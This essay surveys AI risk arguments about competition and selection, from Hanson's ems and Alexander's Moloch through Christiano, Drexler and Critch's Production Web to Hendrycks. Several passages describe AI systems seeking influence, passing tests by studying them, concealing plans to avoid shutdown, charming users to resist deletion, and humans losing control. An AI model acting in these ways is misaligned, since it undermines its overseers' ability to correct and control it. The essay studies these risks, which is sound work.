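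Alexander also thought Hanson's ems were too human. He expected employers to suppress ems' interest in sex or rest almost as soon as they could, and to continue until ems were "cogs" with nothing interesting left in their minds. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that such traits survive because they are useful. Workers who take breaks produce more, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and affection helps people form working relationships. He thought an em economy would copy people like Alexander, who combined a demanding job with a great deal of writing. He added that he was offering no long-term assurances.

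The reassurance may not last long, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Hanson's reply. An em altered to use 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so firms would have a strong incentive to pay for research into alterations. Hanson's answer depends on his assumption that few alterations work.

Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that employers would not need to alter anybody, because they could choose to copy a few humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that most of Hanson's detail about em society would then be wrong. Hanson argues in the book that productive people today tend to be married, religious and agreeable, so selecting for productivity would bring these traits along. This is Price's point about gold and silver again, and it depends on the correlation holding among ems. It might not, because traits that help a human career might not help a copy that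 exists for an hour.

Another reviewer, on the blog Computational Complexity (2016), thought Hanson expected more rationality from ems than humans usually show, and doubted that they would accept short lives. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying less on rationality than on cultural adaptation. Cultural adaptation is the stronger basis for his argument, because selection can spread an attitude without anyone reasoning their way to it.

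### From emulations to other AI

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) identified the assumptions that depend on human-level intelligence being hard to understand as the most uncertain. Hanson expected emulations to come first, but so far nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that learned from data already do paid work.

The argument about wages still applies to such systems, and is in some ways simpler because nobody has to find a worker who will accept low pay. The owner runs another copy whenever it will earn more than its computing costs, and a human who does the same work cannot charge much more than the copy does. A developer with no close competitor can keep its price higher. Hanson also expected this for emulations, since whoever paid for an emulation's training would need to recover the cost. Work is also still concentrated among a few originals, because a company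 can sell one trained system to millions of customers. Shulman extended his own argument in the same way at the Oxford Martin School's seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), where he spoke of superorganisms of intelligent software in general.

The human starting point does not carry over to other AIs. Hanson's ems keep their friendships and sense of fun because nobody knows how to take a brain apart and reorganise it. Developers can retrain an AI system, and it may never have had these traits. An economy of other AIs could therefore start where Alexander feared the em economy would end. Hanson recognised this limit in 1994, when he wrote that the upload era would end once AI reached human level at a competitive cost, and that it was particularly hard to see beyond that.

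In Hanson's scenario, a lineage of emulations earns money, buys hardware and copies itself, so selection acts directly on its values. An AI system that owns nothing spreads only when developers and customers choose it, and the firm keeps the wealth. Selection then favours systems that sell and firms that use them well, whatever the systems might value. The argument about the frontier does not depend on ownership, because it applies to any colonists whose descendants resemble them.

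## Who brought competition back into AI risk writing before 2020?

Scott Alexander wrote about competition in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), two years before he reviewed *The Age of Em*. In the Bible, Moloch is the god to whom people sacrificed their children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever makes modern civilisation cruel. Alexander argued that the cause of this cruelty is competition that nobody controls.

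### Sacrifice under competition

Alexander describes a pattern he calls a multipolar trap, in which a competitor can gain an advantage by giving up something people value. Those who do this prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the valued thing is gone.

In one example, rats settle on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, until no rat makes art and any sect that revives it dies out. Selection acts on the rats' ways of life, through hunger.

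Not all of Alexander's 14 examples involve selection. In one, a clothing manufacturer wants to pay its workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. The threat of bankruptcy may change the firm's behaviour before any firm fails. Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it. No type of citizen is spreading at another's expense, so this is a failure of coordination without selection. The difference affects the remedy. If everyone in that country stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, whereas on the island a single sect that resumed the search for extra food would restart the process.

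Alexander thought four things had so far kept competitive traps from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken all of them. A coffee plantation, for example, has to make coffee that people like and offer jobs that people will take. If a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition will favour using it. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation's owners no longer have any reason to care what its workers want.

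Alexander also discussed a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Quiverfull movement of Christians who aim for very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they started at 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while others had two, they would be about half of the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, since 2 × 4³ is 128, against 98 for everyone else. But Alexander pointed out that, by the movement's own account, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the same were true of Quiverfull children, the movement would shrink by a fifth each generation instead of quadrupling, and would be below 1% of the population after three. In terms of Price's equation, poor transmission would outweigh strong selection. People can copy ideas faster than they can have children, so the mainstream's ideas prevail. Alexander did not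 find this very reassuring, because ideas can also spread without being true or good for anyone.

His remedy was a singleton, a superintelligence with human values that he hoped would act as a gardener for the universe and suppress every competition that threatened those values. He recognised that this depended on a fast takeoff. He thought humanity would be doomed if several superintelligences arose together, but that self-improvement might be fast enough for one to get far ahead. In 2014, therefore, competition returned to AI risk writing mainly as a reason to want a singleton, which Bostrom had recommended ten years earlier.

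A critic on the blog Nintil found the essay too pessimistic because Alexander seemed to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and thought niceness could triumph if people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. This is a good objection to the traps that are only failures of coordination, because a few people willing to act first or punish cheats can make cooperation worthwhile for everyone else. It is weaker against the example of the rats, since the unselfish ones would leave fewer descendants. Other readers objected to Alexander's remark that a monarch stands outside all competition. A monarch depends on generals and officials, and must compete to keep their support.

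### Firms that trade without people

In a later Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander asked what competition among firms would do if machines could fill every role in them. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, and each change raises profits. An automated fund then buys its shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated firms. The economy keeps growing, but the growth no longer benefits anyone. In this scenario, selection acts on firms and their management practices, and the more profitable ones spread.

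Alexander himself raised the objection that somebody must want the products. He imagined a mining-robot company and a steel company that could trade robots for steel forever without a human customer. But he thought such a loop would arise only by accident, because the first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to those companies, and so on. He worried more about long chains of this kind, in which each firm serves the one before it slightly badly. As an illustration, if each of 100 firms in a chain passed on 98% of what the previous one wanted, about 13% would remain at the end.

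He also considered a rich person who gives 0.1% of the world's money to an automated charity that supports mathematics. He reasoned that such entities would be only as powerful as their share of the money, so most of the economy would still serve humans. That conclusion holds only while the shares stay fixed. If the charity reinvested enough to grow by 5% a year while human wealth grew by 3%, it would own half of all wealth after about 360 years.

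The first reader to comment on Alexander's scenario objected that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if machines made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million very rich owners would remain, and the economy could change only as fast as people put AIs in charge. This is a strong objection to the idea that human demand would vanish by itself, but most people would still depend on the owners, and Alexander thought that even the owners would struggle to control firms that could look for loopholes in any rule. He himself doubted the scenario for a different reason, which was that he expected a superintelligence to emerge in some laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around AI. The scenario needed Hanson's assumption that no intelligence explosion was near.

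### Why the speed of takeoff mattered

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended that assumption more carefully in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so this is slow only compared with the standard story. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it throughout the economy.

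If he is right, many firms and states will use AIs of similar ability for years, so selection will have time to act. If firms review their methods every quarter, a four-year takeoff contains 16 rounds of selection. Sixteen rounds are enough for the 50% growth advantage in the earlier worked example to produce a majority, but far too few for the 5% advantage.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how a world with fairly broad deployment of AI might go wrong. He wrote that such deployment becomes less likely as progress gets faster. With a very fast takeoff, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside one AI laboratory.

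### Getting what one can measure

Part I of Christiano's post starts from the idea that goals are easier to pursue when success can be tested quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives.

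Machine learning selects among huge numbers of strategies by keeping those that score well on measurable results. Christiano therefore expected it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Companies would at first profit by serving their customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces would learn to create a false sense of security. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures, but in time that task would become too complicated for unaided human reasoning.

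Paul Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and educated observers could reasonably dispute whether the machines' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Humans would gradually lose their influence over where society was going, which he called "going out with a whimper".

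### Influence-seeking that training keeps

Part II concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. Machine learning tries many policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that do well on a training objective.
2. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also do well on the objective, because doing well is how it gets deployed and trusted.
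3. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that the developers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seeking policies may be common.
4. After deployment, such policies use their position to gain more influence, and come to dominate unless something suppresses them.

He did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Developers modify successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if its idea of the goal was still imperfect by then, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better idea of the goal.

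This argument joins two evolutionary comparisons that earlier writers had mostly kept apart, one about training and one about competition. Step 2 requires only that training fails to remove influence-seekers, not that it favors them.

Testing can increase the share of systems that seek influence. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of deployed systems seek influence and that only systems that pass each round of tests are kept. If 90% of honest systems pass each round, but 99% of influence-seekers pass because they study the tests, the influence-seekers become the majority after 49 rounds. Christiano argued that suppressing influence-seeking works only while the people or programs doing it understand more than the systems they are checking. Once those programs are themselves produced by machine learning, they come under the same selection pressure.

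Paul Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to be useful and harmless at first. They would become dangerous once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, because the systems would then gain more by taking control than by cooperating. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carried it out. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he described a slower way that the loss of control could become irreversible. He compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the machines, would oppose reversing the change.

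Within a few weeks, Hanson replied on his blog to Christiano's 2019 post. He saw both parts of it as cases of the principal-agent problem, in which somebody who acts for another person pursues different interests. Economists have studied this problem at length, he wrote, and their work does not suggest that losses grow very large when the agent is much cleverer than the principal. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that literature to see how it applied to AI. They found that its models rarely include a principal who is far less capable than the agent, so it provides little evidence for either side. Christiano still has to explain why AI would be different, because clients already use lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. But courts and licensing bodies run by humans of similar ability oversee those professionals, and Christiano expected AI to take over such checks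 as well.

### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned the focus on a single agent in a different way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. Researchers already automate parts of AI research, and as they automate more of it, the technology improves itself through a distributed process, without any one program rewriting itself. Drexler argued that the world would have services of comparable ability before anyone could build a superintelligent agent.

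Drexler's model leads to a world of many AIs without requiring a slow takeoff, since the research process could speed up greatly. He allowed that rapid progress might concentrate AI capabilities in a few hands, but thought his model was also compatible with many developers.

Drexler's report includes a table comparing evolved and engineered systems. Organisms must survive continuously and succeed by reproducing, while engineers can run a program only when they need it and judge it by how well it serves its purpose. Organisms also learn individually, whereas a company with a million self-driving cars can pool their experience, train one system, test it and copy it to every car. So he described selection by developers and clients, who choose the services that do their tasks best. Pooled learning also leaves no differences among the copies for selection to act on, though fleets from rival companies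 could still compete.

Drexler regarded competition among services as a safeguard, because one system can propose a plan, another can criticise it, and a client can consult either. He also argued that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. Speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a car, while quality matters more in strategy. A system able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest excellent options to a person.

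Critics answered that many customers want agents. Someone who wants more money would pay a great deal for an AI that could earn it with hardly any supervision, and a collection of separate services does not provide this. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that AIs that act will outcompete AIs that only advise, because waiting for a human is slow and acting is a good way to learn. This objection weakens Drexler's contrast between fitness for a purpose and reproductive fitness, since in a market the services that best serve paying customers are also the ones that spread. Drexler acknowledged part of the problem, warning of services that please the people they harm and of people who might deliberately build agents to make money without limit.

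### Value erosion and structural risk

Alexander's essay also interested academic researchers. In a post titled *Moloch*, a member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the institute might do some research on the idea. Four years later, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI governance, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). Its list of extreme risks includes the erosion of values by competition, in which firms and states repeatedly face a steep trade-off between what they ultimately care about and gaining wealth or power. Those that choose wealth or power gain on the others, so competition selects for actors willing to give up other values.

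An optimist could object that two centuries of intense competition have coincided with rising incomes and longer lives. Alexander's coffee plantation example suggests that firms had to offer people something because they needed workers and customers. Whether history is a good guide therefore depends on whether firms will continue to need people.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued more broadly that policymakers divided the dangers of AI too neatly into accidents and misuse, and so looked only at the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which arises from the incentives around a technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed that decision partly to a fear that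 an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. Changing the competitive pressures as well as the software would help prevent such deaths.

Structural risk does not require selection. For example, AI may make two states more likely to fight by making a first strike look attractive, even if neither grows at the other's expense. The category's breadth is also its main weakness. Incentives contribute to nearly every accident and crime, so calling a risk structural does not by itself identify which incentive to change or who could change it.

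### The arguments compared

| Argument | Unit of selection | Pressure | What is lost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meditations on Moloch* | Ways of life, firms, states, ideas | Scarcity and rivalry | Anything that people can trade for an advantage | A singleton with human values |
| Slate Star Codex on the ascended economy | Firms and their management practices | Profit | Human purposes in the economy | AI that shares human ethics |
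| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Strategies | Measurable results | Human influence over society's direction | AI that tries to do what people intend |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Policies, then deployed systems | Training scores, then influence | Control, perhaps suddenly | The same, with better ways to detect influence-seeking |
| Drexler | Services | Usefulness to developers and clients | Possibly users' interests, through seductive services | Limited tasks, rival systems as critics, human oversight |
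| Dafoe | Firms and states | Wealth and power | Values that reduce competitiveness | Cooperation and governance |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | None required | Incentives around the technology | Safety and peace | Changes to those incentives |

Yudkowsky's 2007 conditions for cumulative adaptation rule out none of these arguments, which need at most sorting.

The proposed remedies changed along with the expected speed of takeoff. Alexander proposed a singleton in 2014, while the main proposals in writing from 2018 and 2019 were better training, human oversight and agreements among rivals. These all need time and, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2004, wide adoption.

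## How can humanity lose control in Critch's stories when no single AI seizes power?

Christiano's main remedy in *What failure looks like* was AI that tries to do what people intend, which researchers call aligned AI. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that this would be enough. He had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

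### From one system to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described AI use as delegation and classified it by the number of people and systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person or well-organised institution relies on one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems. Most technical work on catastrophic risk had studied single/single delegation.

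Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis was that single/single delegation would not last once it worked. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own version.

The thesis leaves open whether a world of many AI systems would go badly. Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as grounds for optimism, because in it governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. As grounds for pessimism, they cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted to cause a sudden collapse in share prices. They thought it wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world needed the answers.

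Critch and Krueger also sketched how people might lose their economic influence. Suppose companies run by AI outcompete all the others and can supply one another with everything from ore to finished machines. People could then no longer influence these companies by refusing to work for them or buy from them. Nobody would have built this economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. They thought this economy would probably be dangerous, because humans can survive in only a small fraction of the states the Earth could be in.

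### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, turned this sketch into a story called the Production Web:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to make "management assistants", and managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
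2. Companies that make little use of the software fall behind, so the others automate more and more.
3. The most automated companies make deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Together, firms in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can operate without anything from outside the group.
4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. Everyone can buy plenty of cheap goods.
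5. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need for audits. Lawyers struggle to show that the companies are doing harm, because consumers are so well supplied.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and meet people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
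7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

In this story, people lose control without anyone attacking them, because they still depend on companies that no longer need them. Alexander had thought that a loop of firms without human customers would arise only by accident. Critch's firms have a reason to form one, because a company that can close a deal in seconds loses time whenever it deals with slower companies.

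### What happens if one firm drops out?

Critch called the competition in this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process among many agents that tends to reach the same result whichever of them carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, wrote in a comment that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

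Suppose the board of one automated freight company gets worried and brings back its human managers. The company becomes slower and more expensive, and its customers move to other automated freight companies. The rest of the web goes on as before. The board must then either automate again or let the company shrink.

In the earlier worked example, removing individual firms helps little. If a government closed half of the fast-growing firms at the start, the rest would become the majority after 14 periods instead of 12. If it instead cut the fast-growing firms' growth rate from 50% to 5%, they would take 95 periods. Critch likewise thought it could be easier to change the competitive pressure than to change particular firms. He saw giving each AI a strong preference against human extinction as a complementary measure, and thought both were probably necessary.

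Critch also varied the story to show that the order of events does not matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries must do the same or lose importance.

The process is robust only if other firms can replace one that drops out. If a single company made a component that every automated firm needed, closing that company could stop the whole web.

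### Misalignment or failed coordination?

In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the software in the story simply fails to serve its owners, which is the familiar alignment problem. Christiano agreed. He accepted that a well-aligned firm would automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible, but said it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He therefore asked why the companies would pursue production for its own sake. He argued that if food or oxygen ran short, aligned AIs would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories, and that an aligned chief executive would also warn the board.

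Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect is unsafe. This reasoning holds only if the errors compound without anyone correcting them. He also thought that competition would lead owners to accept less alignment. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board until the board decides the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

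Christiano replied that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners content day to day while drifting further from what they really want. This is a fair criticism of the 2021 story, in which nobody understands the networks of numbers that are the companies' true objectives, and board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

But well-aligned AIs could still ruin their owners if each company's production harmed everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each with a separate group of owners. Each unit of production earns a company's owners 1 and does damage worth 3, spread equally over all 1,000 groups. The owners lose only 0.003 from their own company's unit, so an AI that serves them perfectly will produce it. When every company produces one unit, each group gains 1 and loses 3. An enforceable agreement to limit production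 would help, but aligning each AI better with its owners would not.

Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, thought that aligned AIs would make such an agreement easy to reach. They would warn leaders that unrestrained competition was about to kill them, and a few governments and the companies under their authority could stop it. He noted that these governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much less serious reasons. He compared reaching the agreement to avoiding nuclear war, where each side's own survival is at stake, and thought that reasonably good alignment of each AI with its user would remove most of the risk.

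Critch was less confident that governments would act in time. He imagined a country in which a faction that values efficiency above everything else gradually gains influence, too subtly to prompt the country's leaders or their rivals to meet about it. The country becomes more productive, and to keep up, its rivals let similar factions grow. He gave at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over.

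The two sides also disagreed about how much a firm or country gains by neglecting human values. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while others save 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, at about 31%. Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but expected the advantage of neglecting them to be larger during the early years of competition.

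Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, thought the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either of the two failures. Critch thought extra research would achieve more on cooperation, because technology companies already have strong incentives to make their systems do what they want. Christiano and Shah thought it would achieve more on alignment.

### How Darwinian is the Production Web?

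Like structural risk, a robust agent-agnostic process does not have to involve selection. For example, in another of Critch's stories, two countries each promise to destroy the other if attacked, and a faulty detection system sets off a war. The result is the same whether a machine or a misinformed human orders the strike.

The Production Web does involve selection, because firms differ in how automated they are, the more automated ones grow faster, and firms that automate tend to stay automated. No AI has to copy itself or want to spread, since firms copy the software for ordinary business reasons.

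How much of the change is due to selection depends on what one counts. Suppose that five of ten firms are automated and five are run by humans. Two of the human-run firms then fail and the other three automate, so every surviving firm is automated. The failures alone would have raised the automated share from 50% to 62.5%, and this increase is the selection term in Price's equation. The remaining 37.5 percentage points come from the three firms that automated, and they belong to the equation's other term. If one counts management methods instead of firms, the whole change is selection, because each conversion replaces one method with a copy of another.

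Critch's stories depend on strong competitive pressure. One reader had asked everyone they mentored to study his post, but thought he exaggerated how efficient markets are. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation.

Selection is also a better explanation of why firms automate than of what they do afterwards. Critch argued that the parts of rival societies that specialise in production would cooperate with one another so well that they would overwhelm their own societies. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would select against that kind of cooperation. This is a strong objection to the idea that the web would develop a common purpose. But the companies could destroy the farmland and water without a common purpose,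 as long as each gained by using a little more.

In Critch's fastest story, which is closer to biology, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency copy one another's successful tactics, then build factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until its materials run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 13 billion in 13 days. The three organisations that own the factories avoid a war by agreeing to divide the Earth among themselves, and they leave humans out of the bargain.

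### Critch's later versions

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell classified large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In five of the six categories, an identifiable group makes the technology. That group may underestimate the technology's impact, misjudge its effects, ignore the harm, or intend the harm, as a criminal group or a state might. The Production Web belongs to the remaining category, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single group is primarily accountable.

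In their version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status instead of maximising production. The software learned this goal by imitating human business leaders, which partly answers Christiano's question about where the goal came from. The ending is also less certain, because people might manage to shut the companies down, though this would cause decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine.

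Critch and Russell wanted governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They also wanted one or more institutions to monitor the world's automated companies and check whether people could still shut down or redirect them. They recognised that rules adopted in only a few places might only change where harmful algorithms run. Critch's story of countries relaxing their rules to attract business suggests that regulators, too, would come under competitive pressure.

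By 2024 Critch was calling the danger "industrial dehumanization". In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated an 80% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence before the end of 2029. He expected a growing and increasingly powerful minority of people to accept an economy that no longer needed humans. He responded by working in healthcare technology, because industries that look after people make money only while there are people to look after, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for them. Some readers doubted that anyone could keep such industries strong. One also argued that AI advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably kill them sooner in some other way.

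Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classified ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They distinguished killing that nobody intends from killing intended by states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. Their story of unintended killing adds politics to the Production Web. People befriend robots, and many countries grant robots legal rights. Robots then take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most people starve because they lack the money to buy food and the votes to change the law. Machines kill some violent protesters on purpose, but the starvation results from land decisions that are profitable for whoever makes them. Critch and Tsimerman present this outcome as avoidable but leave solutions to others, because any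 solution raises the question of who should hold the power to enforce it.

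## Does natural selection favour AIs over humans, as Hendrycks argued?

Critch was mainly interested in why companies would hand control to machines, and he made few predictions about the machines' character. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, used evolutionary theory to make such predictions. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and he wrote the paper for a general audience. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

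1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks argued that even if some developers succeed in building altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones, and he expected those to outcompete the altruistic ones.

### What counts as selfish

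Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, or that of similar agents, at the expense of others. An organism's information is its genes, and an AI's is its code, weights or design. The agent need not intend to spread it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

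Under this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it does a job so well that an employer dismisses the staff, even if the AI has no concept of human beings. An AI also behaves selfishly if it charms users so much that they protest when the company wants to delete it, or if it helps engineers build more capable but less understandable systems.

Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to defend but weaker as a warning. It covers both an AI that replaces a bookkeeper and a far more dangerous one that conceals its plans to avoid being switched off. Evidence that AIs of the first type will spread is not evidence that AIs of the second type will.

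### Evidence that the conditions hold

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's principles, in a version close to Godfrey-Smith's. He expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different systems, and because groups of varied models make better predictions than one model. For example, if three independent models are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Hendrycks argues that this benefit would not give AIs a reason to keep people in such groups, just as adding toddlers does not improve a jury of adults. If one of the three members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 76.8% of the time, compared with 80% for one good model alone.

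Inheritance requires only that each generation resemble the last. Developers copy and adjust existing models, and they reuse designs and data even when they train a new one from scratch. AIs may also imitate one another. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because users preferred it, and when Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer, it built the replacement on Chrome's underlying technology.

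People also adopt some AIs more widely than others. Accuracy and low cost help an AI spread, but appearing more useful than it is, or being hard to remove, may help too. If a company can easily switch off one system but relies on another for its daily work, it is more likely to keep the second when it next makes cuts.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI has become harder to inspect as it has improved. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could examine. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself and was much stronger, but nobody could examine its reasoning in the same way. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but little evidence about AIs' motives, since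 AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more inclined to deceive.

In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks (2024) argues that selection will act on AIs and that the risk depends on how strongly it does. He says its strength depends on how much AIs vary, how fast they adapt and how hard their makers compete. He expects all three to be high, and in the paper he suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

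Hendrycks's figure of a billion generations in 80 years works out to one every 2.5 seconds. Software can copy itself that fast, but selection can act only after some copies have done better than others. If success depends on customers or on results in the physical world, each generation must last long enough for customers to respond or for those results to appear. The figure is therefore plausible only for AIs that compete mainly with one another inside computers.

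### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a fictional story. Companies begin by using AI for routine work such as email, and people check the results. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money and managers drop them. They then give the systems open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some companies instruct their AIs never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones instruct them not to get caught. An AI that may break the law has all the options of one that may not, plus some others, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. Eventually AIs design their successors, and the original designers' intentions cease to matter.

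Military competition could produce the same result even if everyone understands the danger. Suppose commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy uses them. They may reasonably accept the risk, and so may the enemy. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

The story about firms needs only sorting, since the companies choose among instructions that people wrote. Hendrycks goes further by predicting "fitness maximisers", AIs that edit their own values until they care only about spreading. An AI could become one in a single step by deliberately rewriting itself, but he gives no reason why an AI with other values would choose to.

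### Why human cooperation might not extend to AI

Evolution also produced cooperation, so Hendrycks examines the main mechanisms behind it and asks whether they would protect people from advanced AIs.

| Mechanism | How it supports cooperation | Why it may fail between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Those who help expect help in return | People may have little to offer far more capable AIs |
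| Reputation | Others help those known to be helpful | A good name among humans is worth little once their help is |
| Kinship | Relatives carry much of the same information | AIs resemble one another far more than they resemble people |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups defeat divided ones | Groups made up only of AIs may defeat mixed groups |
| Moral reasoning | Wiser agents may become kinder | AIs may reach a morality that is bad for people, or ignore it |

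Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if r × b > c, where r is their relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. If relatedness is zero, no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks's sentence on this has the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Kinship among AIs could even do harm, because it would favour AIs that help one another at people's expense.

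In his argument about reciprocity, Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to give them. But as long as people own the computers and decide which programs run, they control what an AI needs to persist. Reciprocity with AIs fails only after people have lost that control, so its failure cannot explain how they lose it.

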